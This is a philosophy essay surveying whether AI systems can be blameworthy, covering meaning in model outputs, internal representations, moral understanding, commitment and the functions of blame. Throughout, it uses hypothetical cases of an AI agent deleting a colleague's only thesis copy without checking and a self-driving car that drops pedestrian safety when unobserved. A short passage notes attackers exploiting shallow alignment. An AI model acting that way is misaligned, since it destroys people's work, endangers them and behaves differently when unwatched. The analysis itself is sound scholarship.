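Altehenger and colleagues claim only attributability, and they could agree that accountability requires an agent who can own its actions and answer for them. Travis the taxi driver is ruthless even if he has never reflected on himself. The demand for intrinsic intentionality is a more serious problem for them, because a desire for profit has to be about profit.

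### Whether the words mean anything

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that words have a meaning on a given occasion only if they are produced with the right intentions, and that language models have no such intentions.

In their main example, Sita sees something stuck in a window, thinks it is the flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". It is a cricket bat, as everyone else can see. Her listeners naturally take her to mean the cricket bat, and on that reading her sentence is true. Yet most people would judge that she said something false. What "bat" meant when she said it depended on what she intended, even though nobody around her would have guessed it.

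The point is supposed to hold for all words, since any string of marks could mean anything in some possible language, so something has to connect a speaker to the conventions of one particular language. The intentions can be implicit. Sita doesn't have to think about the conventions of English, as long as her thought about the animal explains why she says "bat".

Hattangadi and Schoubye argue that models lack even implicit intentions, for several reasons. Software cuts text into tokens for efficiency, without regard to meaning, and gives "bat" the same number whether it stands for the animal or the cricket bat. The same kind of network can learn from proteins or brain scans, and nothing about the numbers it processes marks them as language. Someone who tells you how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University remembers that the F train goes there, whereas a model has stored only which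 tokens are likely to follow which. They say the model's reply has "ersatz meaning", like an ant's trail that happens to spell an English sentence, which we can read and even learn from although the ant hasn't told us anything.

The argument from the shared number is weak. Goldstein and Levinstein explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that a token's number only determines its starting point, a list of numbers that is the same in every context. Each layer then revises the list based on the earlier tokens. By the later layers, "bat" after "the vampire" can have a very different list from "bat" after "the cricketer's". The shared starting point therefore doesn't prevent the model from distinguishing the two uses, though whether either list is about bats is a further question.

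Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, think that a model's output could keep quite a lot of its meaning even if the model had no attitudes. A photocopied page about Shakespeare still refers to Shakespeare, although the photocopier intends nothing. A model's new sentences might inherit meaning in a similar way, because the individual words come from meaningful text and the model reliably turns intelligible input into intelligible output. Hattangadi and Schoubye reply that the model isn't sensitive to meaning, because training would have produced exactly the same weights if people had written all the same text in a language with the same grammar but wildly different meanings.

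The invention of names is a harder case for anyone who denies that models have attitudes. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure, make up a new name for that person and state some facts about them. It produced "Marion Starlight", who wrote a pamphlet against the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. This is plainly Robespierre, but nobody had ever called him "Marion Starlight", so the name can't have inherited its reference from the training text. In a second task, a model would draw a new picture out of keyboard characters, name its parts and describe it using those names, so even the things named would be new.

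On a standard theory, giving something a new name requires an intention to refer to it. Lederman and Mahowald consider whether the intention could belong to the people who rated the model's replies, its developers, the user or the reader, and find a difficulty with each. For example, the user's intentions seem unnecessary, because they judge that the model's new name "Marion Starlight" would still refer to Robespierre if a program stringing words together at random had produced the same request. They conclude that such names are some evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions, at least if interpretationism is true. On that view, having attitudes means behaving in ways that attitudes explain well.

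I would not rely much on this evidence. A sceptic will deny that the name refers to anyone when nobody wrote the request, and Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy with the idea that the invented names mean nothing. Even if the model does intend to call Robespierre "Marion Starlight", that intention is very different from ill will.

### Chatbots as fictional characters

*Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory 2023) proposes that a chatbot's output is literally meaningless, but that people who talk to it need not be deluded, because they are playing a game of make-believe. The theory comes from Kendall Walton. A chatbot's output is a prop that prompts us to imagine somebody speaking, just as a doll prompts children to imagine a baby, and the output has meaning within that fiction. We can still learn from it, as we learn from a pocket calculator while talking as if it answered our questions.

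Mallory's best-known case is ELIZA, an early program by Joseph Weizenbaum that parodied a psychotherapist by turning people's remarks into questions. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on it for months, but after a few exchanges she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum thought this showed "powerful delusional thinking". Mallory points out that if she had really believed the therapist was real, she would presumably have thought she was among the first to meet a new form of life, and might have worried about switching it off at night. More likely she was typing about private matters and didn't want a colleague watching.

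On this view, resenting a chatbot for an insult would be like hating Iago. Within the play, Iago is malicious and hating him makes sense, but outside it there is nobody to blame. This seems a good account of many people's anger at chatbots. It works less well for an agent that can run commands. If the agent deletes someone's thesis, the file is gone from a real disk, and the surrounding program would have run the command whether or not anybody imagined a character behind it. A fictionalist can answer that a stage dagger might really cut an actor while the murderous intent remained fictional. This answer is consistent, but it assumes that nothing in the machine amounts to an attitude, which the theory of make-believe doesn't show.

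Mallory acknowledges that whether a network represents anything is a separate question from whether its text means anything. A parrot's brain may represent a great deal although its words mean nothing. Goldstein and Levinstein make the same point with the example of someone who reads French sentences aloud without knowing French. We may doubt that the sentences mean anything when this person says them, but not that the person has beliefs and desires. So if a model's outputs are meaningless, we lose a piece of evidence, because we can't treat "this is somebody's thesis" as an admission, but the agent may still have had an attitude to the thesis. Hattangadi and Schoubye argue from the absence of the relevant attitudes to the claim about meaning, and they support that premise with facts about tokens and training. None of this applies to Tesber, which doesn't use words.

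### A board inside a network

The better way to test the sceptical view is to look inside a model. Goldstein and Levinstein rely heavily on an experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) with the board game Othello, in which players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Li and colleagues trained a small language model only on lists of moves, such as "F5 D6 C3", with no description of the rules or the board. The model learned to give high probabilities to legal moves, though there are far too many possible games to memorise. It did equally well on games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves when the researchers left all those games out of the training data.

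To find out how, they used probes. A probe is a small separate program trained to predict some fact from only the model's activations, the numbers that pass through the network while it processes an input. Here the probes predicted whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of just 1.7%.

This alone doesn't show that the model keeps track of the board, because the activations might record only the list of moves, and the probe might have learned to compute the board from them. So the researchers edited the activations mid-game, changing the numbers that the probe read as a disc of one colour to those for the other, and let the model continue. Its predictions changed to fit the edited board, even when no legal sequence of moves could produce that board, so the model can't have been looking up memorised games.

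That is good evidence against the comparison with a thermometer. People decide what a thermometer's scale stands for, whereas Li and colleagues had to discover what the activations stood for, and the model used those activations to predict the next move. If the activations encode a white disc where there is a black one, the model's predictions go wrong in the corresponding way. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models in general meet the main conditions philosophers have set for representation: their internal states carry information about the world, affect what the models do, support something like ordinary reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from a process of selection.

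However, later work suggests that the Othello model computes its moves from the board using thousands of one-off rules rather than a few simple principles, which makes its processing look less like thought. Keshet could also reply that being organised in the right way doesn't make a state meaningful "for the system itself". But Keshet gives no test for this apart from the capacities that people have and models supposedly lack, so no discovery about the inside of a model could count against the argument.

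The experiment leaves open whether the model wants anything. The model learned to predict legal moves, not winning ones. It represents every disc on the board, but nobody has shown that it prefers black or white.

Goldstein and Levinstein think models clearly have representations, but they leave open whether models have beliefs and desires, which also require stable dispositions to act. Agents that plan a software project, write the code and fix it when tests fail do behave as if they had goals. But the user sets those goals, an agent may start each session with no memory of the last, and a small change of wording can change what a model does. Goldstein and Levinstein think instability is potentially the most serious threat to attributing a psychology to language models. So their evidence could at most establish that our agent represented the folder as holding someone's thesis. That would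 matter for blame, because it would rule out the excuse that the agent had no way to take the owner into account, but it would not show that the agent was indifferent to her.

### Taking machine cognition at face value

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, start from what anyone can observe, without waiting for evidence from inside the models. When asked for the capital of France, ChatGPT understands the question and answers it. They then add inferences we make about people. Anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it, and anything that knows things believes them. Answering is an action, actions involve intentions, and intentions involve goals. They conclude that language models are full linguistic and cognitive agents.

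Cappelen and Dever offer the links as evidence, not as definitions. If you see Jones standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand, you conclude that he is the murderer, even though he could be innocent. Likewise, thought experiments about systems that behave like us but have no minds show only that the evidence might mislead, which we already knew. A sceptic has to name some feature that models lack and show that minds require it. Cappelen and Dever also reject the inference from "it predicts text" to "it just predicts text", just as we wouldn't infer that Michael Jordan is only a basketball player because he is a basketball player.

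Of the three replies, only this one tries to show outright that these systems have attitudes, and it depends on whether answering is linked to believing and wanting in machines as it normally is in people. A language model learned to answer from an enormous quantity of text written by people, so we would expect it to sound like them whether or not it believes or wants anything. Its answers are therefore much weaker evidence of attitudes than a person's answers are.

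Another problem is that the links show only that ChatGPT has the goal of answering a question. For the kind of blame that Altehenger and colleagues defend, a system must want some things for their own sake, and its lack of a better desire must explain what it did. In a footnote, Cappelen and Dever suggest that their argument could extend to emotions, virtues and vices, but they don't work this out.

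### Is "it did not care" literal?

Cappelen and Dever offer a useful test for figurative speech, which is that people take it back when challenged. If you say that your fridge is angry with you and someone asks whether fridges can be angry, you explain that the ice machine isn't working. But if you say that ChatGPT told you how to get from Heathrow to central London and someone asks whether it really tells you things, Cappelen and Dever think you will say yes, and that it gave you several routes. They use the same test against Mallory's view that chatbot users are pretending. People who are pretending usually know it and can stop, but people who use chatbots don't say that they were pretending.

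If you said that the agent deleted the thesis because it didn't care about your colleague, and someone asked whether software can care about people, I suspect many of us would back down and say we only meant that nothing in it was set up to protect her work. So "it didn't care" could fail the test even if "it answered me" passes. But the test only shows what speakers believe, so someone who sincerely thought that fridges got angry would not back down, even though they would be wrong.

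The negative form of "it did not care" causes further confusion. Read literally, the sentence is true of anything that cares about nothing, including avalanches, so Keshet can accept it as literally true of every language model. When we say it of Travis, we also mean that he cared about something else, his money, and gave the man's life no weight against it. Both sides therefore agree that the agent had no concern for the colleague, but they disagree about whether it cared about anything at all. "It did not care" can be both literal and a reproach only if the agent did care about something.

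### How ordinary people blame machines

In *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021), Michael Stuart and Markus Kneer tested whether people mean such things literally. They gave 513 participants a story in which a human, a group or a robot run by AI knowingly risks serious harm, which either happens or doesn't. Participants judged how wrong the act was, how blameworthy the agent was, and whether it was reckless or wanted to do harm. Their answers were fairly similar for all three kinds of agent. When participants could say that the robot "knew" or "wanted" things only metaphorically, they mostly didn't. Oddly, they blamed the robot less when harm resulted than when it didn't.

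Yochanan Bigman and colleagues found a difference in the other direction. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (2023) reports eight studies of sex discrimination in hiring, with participants including tech workers and online samples. People were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, apparently because they were less inclined to think the algorithm was prejudiced. They were also less inclined to hold the company responsible. This fits Strawson's account of resentment well, since people were less outraged when they perceived less ill will.

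The most recent of these experiments concerns legal fault. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two cases each, drawn from a set of four: a fake kidnapping, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a loss of business data. The participants divided 100% of the fault between the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. Of the 190 who passed the attention checks on both cases, 69 (36.3%) gave the AI some fault at least once. They did so much more often in some cases than in others:

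| Case | Share of judgments that gave the AI some fault |
|---|---|
| Leaked manuscript | 39.6% |
| Data loss | 37.1% |
| Fake kidnapping | 15.6% |
| Weight-loss plan | 9.5% |

One participant gave the AI 65% of the fault in the data-loss case "because it deleted important business data without checking with anyone first". That reason is close to our complaint about the thesis. Another participant gave the AI 35% but added that it could delete files only because the company's settings allowed it to.

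Nguyen and colleagues also asked participants how well the AI systems they use can plan and control themselves, and how much they can feel pain and pleasure. Both answers were at most weakly correlated with how much participants blamed the AI (0.12 and 0.11, both compatible with zero). So people don't seem to blame an AI mainly because they think it has a rich mental life. But the cases all involved unintended harm, and the training defined fault partly as a lack of reasonable care, so participants could blame the AI for falling below a standard without thinking it had ill will.

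The researchers then told participants that an AI cannot bear legal fault and asked them to divide the fault again. In 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI, participants moved some of its share to the victim or the user rather than all of it to the deploying company. Even after allowing for participants who just scaled up everyone's share in proportion, this happened in 26 of 95. Blaming machines may therefore cost victims money, which is a reason to worry about it whether or not the blame is fitting.

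These experiments measure which attitudes people ascribe to machines, so they cannot show whether the machines have them. People have also ascribed desires to rivers and storms. We can't conclude that a robot is reckless because participants judge it to be, or that an algorithm is fair because they give a lower estimate of its prejudice. The results do bear on claims about speakers, such as whether users of chatbots are pretending. On that question, Stuart and Kneer's findings favour Cappelen and Dever's view over Mallory's.

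Our practice of blaming includes ways of correcting itself. If you resent Abegail for stepping on your foot and then learn that somebody pushed her, you are supposed to stop, even if many bystanders resented her too. So even if, as someone who follows Strawson might object, this practice is all there is to being blameworthy, machines would not become blameworthy just because enough people sincerely blamed them.

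## The view that blame also requires moral understanding

Some philosophers think it would be a mistake to blame the agent that deleted the thesis even if the sceptics are wrong, and the agent really did want to free up disk space and gave the thesis's owner no weight. A two-year-old who drops his father's laptop in the bath to make a big splash also gives his father's work no weight, but we don't think he is callous, because he can't understand why the laptop matters. On this view, blame is a protest against someone's disregard for a moral reason, and disregarding one in the relevant way requires moral competence, which is the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them.

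### Psychopaths

Toddlers lack many abilities at once, so philosophers have mostly tested this view on psychopaths. A psychopath can be an intelligent adult who plans carefully and knows the law, yet feels no guilt and has little or no concern for anyone else.

Levy argues that psychopaths are not blameworthy. He relies on experiments in which they seemed not to distinguish moral rules, such as the rule against hitting people, from conventional ones, such as the rule against talking in class. Someone who sees both as rules that other people happen to enforce may know that the law forbids violence without knowing what is wrong with it. Levy compares this to harming plants unknowingly. Suppose treading on plants harms them in a way that matters morally. Anyone who has walked across a lawn would then have done a lot of harm, but without showing contempt for the grass, or even indifference to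 it. Levy thinks psychopaths are in much the same position when they harm people.

Talbert disagrees. A psychopath knows that his victim is in pain and wants him to stop, but he decides that this is no reason to stop. Talbert thinks this decision insults the victim whether or not the psychopath was capable of seeing things differently, and that she can reasonably protest it.

The plant example seems to help Talbert more than Levy. We already know that treading on a daisy damages it, but in Levy's story we don't know that the daisy has any interests that the damage could set back. A psychopath does know this about his victim. So contempt may require the psychopath to understand that his victim minds, but not why that should matter to him.

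Watson and Shoemaker take a middle position. They think a psychopath's cruelty is attributable to him, so we can judge him cruel, but he isn't accountable for it because he can't understand the demand for regard that people express when they resent him. Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, draws a similar line between agents that can act wrongly and agents that are also accountable for it. The first kind need only be able to act intentionally and have moral concepts, while accountable agents must also understand moral reasons and respond to them. Semler's example of an agent who can act wrongly without being accountable is Lennie in *Of Mice and Men*, who kills animals and eventually a woman without meaning to, and who knows to some extent that he has done something wrong. Semler thinks some psychopaths may be like Lennie, while others may understand morality well enough but not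 care, in which case they are simply bad people.

The middle position suits Altehenger and colleagues, who want only to think badly of Tesber and disapprove of what it did. But Tesber presumably does not know what it is like to be hurt, while even the most callous psychopath knows this from experience.

### Moral zombies

In philosophy of mind, a "zombie" is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person but has no conscious experience. In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) asks whether such a creature could be a moral agent. It would give to charity, betray its friends and protect the vulnerable without feeling guilt, sympathy or pain. Being able to do good and harm isn't enough to make it an agent, since hurricanes can do harm too and we don't consider them agents. Véliz thinks algorithms resemble moral zombies in some of the tasks they perform.

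Her argument that neither is a moral agent has two main steps. First, you need to have felt pain to understand what it means to inflict it. Second, nothing matters to a being that feels nothing, so no fact can be a moral reason for it. Suppose a robot offers to carry your shopping whenever it detects that you are struggling. A neighbour would see your aching arms as a reason to help, but according to Véliz they only trigger an instruction in the robot, which has no desire to relieve you and no idea what aching arms feel like. At most, its values are items on a list with a number beside each. If she is right, raising the number that Tesber attaches to a pedestrian's life would make the car safer without making it more caring.

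Language models have made part of Véliz's argument harder to defend. She wrote that you can only program an algorithm, not persuade it with good reasons, but people now regularly change what a language model does by pointing out something it has overlooked. She could reply that what they point out is just another input that changes the output. But a good reason also changes what happens in a person's brain, so this reply works only if people have something else that models lack, which for Véliz has to be feeling. She also claimed that nothing without sentience would be able to identify ethical problems and respond adequately to them. Language models often identify such problems in text, so to keep the claim she would have to say either that models feel something or that this doesn't count as identifying.

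Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues against the requirement of conscious experience. Believing that Switzerland is a country doesn't feel like anything, even when the belief leads you to pack your passport for Zurich, and wanting a marker to write on a whiteboard doesn't either. Pain is a harder case, but in the thesis Semler points out that we have a third-person concept of pain, which we use when somebody else is hurt, and that a person who has never lost anyone can still have the concept of grief. A man will never know first-hand what it is like to be a woman at his workplace, but he can understand why it matters how his colleagues treat her. Denying this would excuse him too easily when he ignores how they treat her.

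However, all these people have felt something. Someone who has never lost a relative has probably missed a relative who was away. Semler replies that our own experience is often a poor guide, since a person who has only been sad may badly misjudge what depression is like. This shows that having felt something similar isn't enough for understanding, but not that a being could understand suffering without ever having felt anything.

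The few people born unable to feel physical pain are a better test of Véliz's first step. If one of them broke your finger on purpose, you would hardly excuse her because she had never felt pain herself. Véliz could answer that such a person has felt fear or misery, and that this is close enough. But then an agent need only have felt bad in some way, and it is less obvious why a being that had never felt bad couldn't learn from other people that broken fingers hurt and that nobody wants one. It would then have roughly the partial understanding that a psychopath has.

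Semler allows that feeling may be necessary for some parts of moral life, such as some friendships and punishment that aims to make a wrongdoer suffer. On this account, a machine without feelings could in principle be accountable for what it did, though it might be impossible to punish it by making it suffer.

### What a fluent answer is worth

If understanding doesn't require feeling, we need some other way to detect it. Semler divides responsiveness to moral reasons into three abilities: noticing a morally relevant fact, treating it as a reason for or against doing something, and changing one's behavior accordingly. The agent that deleted the thesis had the first ability, or something like it, because it generated a sentence identifying the folder as somebody's thesis. It showed no sign of the second, and went on in the same sentence to state how much space deleting the folder would free.

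For moral understanding, Semler uses a test from the philosopher Alison Hills. Suppose that deleting the thesis was wrong because it was the only copy and its owner hadn't agreed. Someone who understands this should be able to:

1. follow another person's explanation of why it was wrong;
2. explain it in their own words;
3. work out that it was wrong from the facts about the copy and the owner;
4. reach the right conclusion in a similar case, such as a photographer's only negatives;
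5. give the right explanation when told only that the deletion was wrong;
6. do the same for the negatives.

A current language model would very probably pass if asked these questions. Semler, writing about models from 2022 to 2024, thought such performances were superficial. In a 2023 experiment, models often abandoned correct answers when a user objected, even if the objection was invalid. In other tests, models did badly on problems with several steps. Models have since become far better at reasoning, so these failures are weak evidence about current models.

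Another of Semler's objections, which doesn't depend on models making mistakes, is that a model can state a reason without having taken it as a reason. In a 2024 study, people rated ChatGPT's answers to moral questions as better than answers written by humans. Semler finds this unsurprising, since the training text contains a great deal of moral reasoning. We make the same distinction with people. If a colleague gives an eloquent talk about respecting other people's work and then deletes your files, the talk showed only that he can speak well about respect, not that he takes it as a reason.

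Some people know right from wrong but can't explain what they know. The philosopher Paulina Sliwa holds that this knowledge is enough for moral understanding. We would credit a systems administrator with understanding if she never deleted anyone's only copy of a file, even if the only reason she could give was "you just don't". A language model can easily give explanations, and the question is whether they have any connection with what it does.

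We could test this by varying the facts. Suppose we ask a model 100 times whether an agent may delete a colleague's only copy of her thesis, and it answers no 98 times. We then run the same model as an agent on the full disk, 100 times with a backup of the thesis and 100 times without. If it deletes the folder in 90 runs with a backup and in 3 without, its judgement, or something closely tied to it, is probably guiding what it does. If it deletes the folder in 60 runs either way, the judgement isn't guiding it. We should also change something morally irrelevant, such as the folder's name, and check that the numbers stay the same.

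Most of the experiments that Semler reviews tested answers rather than actions. In one exception, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues (2022) had a language model score how immoral each action in a video game was, then used the scores to steer a second system that played the game, which made it behave better. Moral judgements did guide actions in this case, but only because engineers had connected the two systems, and the system that acted didn't make the judgements.

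More recent work suggests that such guidance exists in language models but fails under pressure. *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* (Fleig-Goldstein, 2026) cites Raphaël Millière's criticism that current training produces only "shallow alignment". Models learn to refuse certain requests and repeat certain phrases about safety, without learning to reason about conflicts between norms. An attacker can therefore exploit a conflict between honesty and avoiding harm. The paper also cites a 2025 finding that models do worse on a task when it is part of a larger one. If this also holds for moral judgement, a model might protect the thesis when the folder is its only task, but delete it when clearing the disk is step 14 of 20.

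### Commitment instead of understanding

Fleig-Goldstein thinks we won't be able to identify a model's beliefs and desires from its internals for the foreseeable future, and proposes looking for commitments in its behaviour instead. A system is committed to a goal if it keeps doing as well as its limits allow when those limits change. It finds another way when one is blocked, and it does better when the task gets easier. Fleig-Goldstein calls this a meta-reflective capacity.

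Commitments can be stronger or weaker. One vegan eats meat when she is very hungry and there is nothing else, or when refusing would be rude. Another gives in only when starving on a desert island. Let $F_A$ be the set of conditions that make $A$ break the norm, and $F_B$ the same for $B$. Then $A$ is more strongly committed than $B$ when

$$F_A \subsetneq F_B$$

that is, when everything that defeats $A$ also defeats $B$, and something else defeats $B$ as well. Some people don't compare at all on this measure. If one vegan gives in only to a bad menu and another only to a sensitive host, neither set contains the other.

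By this test, language models have real but limited commitments. GPT-3 would often agree that 3 + 3 is 7 if the user insisted, whereas GPT-4 stuck to 6. An image generator asked for a room with no elephant would draw an elephant, apologise when someone pointed it out, and draw another. Newer models do better at this. Tesber would do badly on a test of its commitment to sparing pedestrians, because it stops behaving well in an empty lane at night, like the shepherd in Plato's story who finds a ring that makes him invisible.

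On Fleig-Goldstein's account, a system that breaks a norm is a candidate for blame if it was committed to that norm. If it had no such commitment, it is incompetent and so not accountable. Altehenger and colleagues blame Tesber because it lacks any concern for the man in the lane, but Fleig-Goldstein would treat a lack like that as a reason not to hold it accountable.

The account has the same consequence for people. Fleig-Goldstein sorts failures by their causes, using the example of a driver who misses a speed-limit sign. If a car was overtaking him dangerously, we excuse him. If he was upset about work, he deserves a ticket. If he was drunk, and is caught drunk twice more, he loses his licence because we no longer think him competent to drive. But we also blame the drunk driver, and much more than the upset one. Fleig-Goldstein even suggests that someone who knowingly does something incredibly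 vile may show so little care for others that we doubt he can reform, and counts this too as undermining competence. It would be odd if people could escape blame by being bad enough. Watson's distinction helps avoid this result, since we can stop making demands on such a person and still think him vile. If so, a lack of commitment does not affect attributability, in machines or in people.

### Blame as a message

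Another reason for requiring understanding is that blame may be a way of addressing someone. *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI* (Gogoshin, 2024) surveys several views of this kind. For Watson, blame communicates a demand for reasonable regard. For Coleen Macnamara, it is a message meant to get a response. For Miranda Fricker, its point is to make the wrongdoer feel remorse, so that the wrongdoer and the person blaming them come to see the wrong in the same way. On any of these views, blame can't achieve its purpose if its target can't understand it. Followers of Strawson can add that to take part in this exchange you must be able to resent other people, recognise their resentment as a demand, and respond to it.

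If you tell a language model that the thesis was irreplaceable, it will probably generate an apology and an account of what went wrong. The image generator also produced apologies for its elephants, so an apology alone is poor evidence that a system understood the message. Better evidence would be the agent checking for backups the next time, but if its weights are fixed and it has no stored notes, a new instance has no trace of the conversation. Fricker's condition is even harder to meet, because she means remorse to be painful. If Véliz is right that these systems feel nothing, none of them can meet it.

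One objection to this view is that people often blame those who can't hear them. Altehenger and Menges (2024), in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, mention American slaveholders and German Nazis, whom we still condemn long after their deaths. But slaveholders could understand the case against slavery while they were alive, and many of them heard it. So people can blame someone who can no longer listen, but blame may still require a target that could once understand moral criticism, and a self-driving car may never have had that ability.

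Unspoken blame is a better counterexample to the communicative views. If Babila steps on your foot to hurt you, and you think she is cruel but keep it to yourself, you have blamed her in the attributability sense without sending or even composing a message. The communicative views fit open resentment, where we want an answer, but they give us no reason to think that a low opinion of someone must be addressed to anyone.

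### What blaming a machine can do

Altehenger and Menges ask whether it makes sense to blame AI systems, which they distinguish from whether AI systems are blameworthy. They list the useful things that blame does among people and consider which of them it would still do when directed at a machine. If enough remain, we have some reason to blame machines, though other considerations could outweigh it. Their main example is a self-driving car that prioritizes getting its passengers home quickly over the safety of pedestrians.

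Altehenger and Menges reject retribution as a reason to blame a car. They don't think it is good in itself that guilty people suffer, and they don't see how blame would hurt a car that feels nothing and doesn't want to be well thought of.

Whether blame could improve the car's behaviour depends on whether the car can learn from it. A supervisor could collect complaints and reprogram the car, or the car could treat the complaints as feedback and adjust itself. Altehenger and Menges think that machines might even take blame better than people do, since a well-designed one wouldn't respond by blaming somebody else, or give in to temptation after learning its lesson. Semler is less optimistic about temptation. A system might correctly judge what it ought to do and still fail to do it because its training inclines it to do something else, rather like a person with a severe addiction.

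The other functions depend much less on the car. They include the three that Altehenger and colleagues claimed for disapproving of Tesber: protest, showing our values and starting a conversation. Talbert wrote that protest is "meant largely for the protester and for his fellow sufferers", so the car doesn't need to understand it. Shoemaker and Manuel Vargas have emphasised that blame shows bystanders what the blamer values. If a robot waiter serves white customers first, a customer who objects shows those served later that she is on their side, even if the robot doesn't understand her objection.

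The last function comes from T. M. Scanlon, who thinks blaming someone means revising your relationship with them because of what they have done. Altehenger and Menges use the example of the butler in Kazuo Ishiguro's *The Remains of the Day*, whose duties include drawing up the staff plan. If he grew careless about it, his employer would give the job to somebody else. An AI system might do the same job well for a long time, then start to prioritize searching the internet for bargains, causing staff to quarrel and some to lose their jobs. The employer would stop relying on it in much the same way. Scanlon allowed that we can withdraw our trust from a ferry company after a fatal accident, so the other party needn't be a person.

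In *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, Tigard (2021) similarly concludes that we can hold machines responsible in some ways, but acknowledges that this departs from the robust responsibility we ascribe to people.

The functions of blame that apply most easily to machines are those that require the least of the target, so blame can serve them without revealing much about the target. Protesters who pull down a statue of a slave trader stand up for his victims, show what they value and start an argument in the newspapers, even though the statue has done nothing wrong. Similarly, you can stop relying on a kettle because it leaks. Altehenger and Menges accept that blame is fully appropriate only when it is fitting and deserved as well as useful, and they leave open whether any machine meets that condition.

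Some of the functions of blame may also depend on what onlookers think of the machine. If the other diners believe the robot waiter has no attitude toward anyone, they will probably think the customer is complaining about the restaurant. If she makes clear that she means the robot, they may conclude she is confused. Her blame sends the intended signal most reliably to people who already think the robot could be at fault.

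Altehenger and Menges also argue that blaming a machine may be justified even if no machine is blameworthy. We usually object to blaming the innocent because it hurts them unfairly. If blame doesn't hurt machines, this objection doesn't apply, and blame's useful functions may be enough to justify it. They admit that blaming the car could let its designer or manufacturer off too easily, though sometimes no human will be culpable, or no culpable human will be present when a victim needs support. Nguyen and colleagues' experiment suggests that this worry is serious, because when mock jurors could no longer assign fault to the AI, they often shifted some of it to the victim or the user.

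Even if blaming a machine harms nobody, it could still be a mistake about the machine. Our disapproval of Tesber might reassure pedestrians, but if Tesber does not understand that they can be hurt, we would be wrong to call it callous.

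## The view that an engineered character cannot ground blame

Suppose engineers build a taxi that understands that pedestrians can be hurt, and it runs one over anyway. Some philosophers would object to blaming it, because other people decided what it would care about. In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, Hakli and Mäkelä (2019) argue that a robot's history would keep it from being responsible for what it did, even if it had every capacity that moral agency requires.

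Most arguments against robot responsibility name a capacity that robots lack, so engineers can respond by promising to add it. Hakli and Mäkelä's *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), an earlier version of the argument from engineered character, avoids this reply because it grants robots consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect on their values.

### The brainwashed philosopher

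The argument relies on a story by the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann works on philosophy for twelve hours every day and enjoys almost every minute. Her colleague Beth is equally talented but values many other things above philosophy, and has thought carefully about why. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann. When persuasion fails, he secretly hires psychologists to find out what makes Ann so productive, and they conclude that it is her unusual ranking of values. Brainwashers then erase Beth's competing values and give her Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann and loves it, and on reflection she approves of her new life, just as Ann would.

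Mele thinks Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, although they now have the same values and reason about them in the same way. If he is right, autonomy depends partly on history. On Mele's account, you do not hold a value authentically if you can neither shed it nor do anything that would put you in a position to shed it, unless you arranged this yourself. A value can be inauthentic in this way even if nobody erased your earlier values. Mele also imagines a devil who creates an agent with some unsheddable values already in place.

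Hakli and Mäkelä think robots are in the same position as the devil's creature. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent is morally responsible only if it is autonomous.
2. An agent is not autonomous when it acts on values that it can't shed, unless it arranged this itself.
3. Every robot has such values, because its designers must give it some goal or it would do nothing at all.
4. What the robot does stems from those values.
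5. So the robot is not morally responsible for what it does.

On this view, machine learning doesn't make a robot blameworthy. A robot that learns from reward may surprise its designers, but they chose the reward function that guides its learning, and Hakli and Mäkelä count that function as one of the robot's values. Hakli and Mäkelä contrast robots with a soldier's son who adopts his father's values and becomes a mercenary, but after a few years of killing comes to doubt those values and becomes a peace activist.

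People don't choose their genes or upbringing either. Hakli and Mäkelä reply that the kind of outside influence matters, not whether there is any. But they also say that a compelled value needn't come from an agent, so an ordinary person's aversion to pain seems to qualify as one. She was born with it, can't shed it, and does a great deal because of it. Altehenger and colleagues make the related point in a footnote that people start with inborn desires and acquire others by learning, and that machines can do the same.

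Another of Mele's stories shows why it matters whether an agent can shed its values. The goddess Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She knows the laws of nature and the exact state of her deterministic universe, so she creates a zygote in a woman called Mary, knowing that it will grow into a man, Ernie, who will bring the event about. In the version that Fischer quotes in *Zygote Argument Remixed*, Mele stipulates that no unsheddable value motivates Ernie, and that Ernie meets a version of Mele's proposed conditions for acting freely. By that standard, design alone doesn't deprive an agent of freedom, and a robot that could revise its deepest goals might be free whoever built it.

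### What the cases were built to test

Philosophers mostly use manipulation cases to argue about determinism. In one by Derk Pereboom, neuroscientists press a button just before Professor Plum starts to reason about his situation. This makes his reasoning so selfish that he decides to kill someone called White. In another by Mele, Sweet Sally goes to bed as one of the kindest people on Earth. Overnight, psychologists erase her values and implant those of Chuck, who enjoys killing people. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour George, is surprised to find that this desire fits everything she values, and kills him that afternoon.

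De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, set out the usual argument that nobody is responsible for anything in a universe where causes determine everything. Its premises are that a person manipulated into killing someone is not responsible for the killing, and that this person does not differ in any relevant way from an ordinary person in such a universe.

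According to Altehenger and colleagues, the main proponents of this argument, including Pereboom and Mele, ask whether blaming the victim in a way that hurts would be unfair or undeserved. If Hakli and Mäkelä mean the same thing, they do not disagree with Altehenger and colleagues, who never claim that Tesber deserves to suffer.

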